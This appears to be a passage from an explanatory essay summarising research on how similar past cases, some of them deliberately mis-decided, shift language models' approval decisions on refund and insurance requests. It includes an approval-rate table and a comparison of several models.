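*Judge AI* (2026) reports that newer language models, acting as appeal judges, almost always upheld a lower court's decision when precedent called for it, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. They were less consistent when precedent called for a reversal.

The experiment closest to a direct test is in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to decide refund, warranty and insurance requests under written policies. In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model in the study. With each request, the researchers showed the model three similar past cases, which were either weak claims that didn't qualify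 under the policy or strong ones that did. They also varied the decisions recorded for these cases, making some deliberately wrong.

The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5 percent.

| Past cases | Recorded as approved | No decision shown | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claims | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |
| Strong claims | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |

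A fortiori reasoning gives a clear answer in two of these conditions: approval when weaker claims succeeded, and denial when stronger ones failed. DeepSeek approved 76.7 percent of requests in the first condition and denied 93.6 percent in the second. Contrast with the past cases could explain much of this pattern without a fortiori reasoning. Even when the past cases showed no decisions, DeepSeek approved about 24 percentage points more requests next to weak claims than next to strong ones. A complaint about ten minutes of hot water may seem less serious next to one from a guest who had no water at all. Many of the past cases also depended on a different clause of the policy, so they were not weaker or stronger in every relevant respect.

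Yao and colleagues also tested six Claude and GPT models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna followed the recorded decisions to some extent. The larger Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear tendency to do so. This is not necessarily a failure, because the instructions told the models to apply the written policy, and some of the recorded decisions were wrong. But when no decisions were shown, all six models approved fewer requests next to strong claims than next to weak ones.

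Even when a search program supplied similar, correctly decided cases, Opus and Sol agreed with human judgments 20 and 15 percentage points less often, respectively, than they did without any cases. Telling DeepSeek to ignore past decisions reduced the effect of the recorded decisions only from 39 to 29 points, so such an instruction is not a reliable remedy.

These results seem to conflict with the gains that Chen and Zhang found. One possible explanation is that Chen and Zhang used GPT-4 Turbo only to judge whether each past case was relevant, and a fixed procedure then combined the decisions. Yao and colleagues gave the models all the cases at once and let them decide. If this explains the difference, it is another reason to let an ordinary program work out what the precedents require.

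Such a program could also provide the missing direct test. In the contact details example, the three examples determine the correct answer in 40 situations. The developer could write several requests for each of these situations, give them to the trained model and count how often it does what the examples require. The other 24 situations would need a separate test, since either answer is consistent with the examples.
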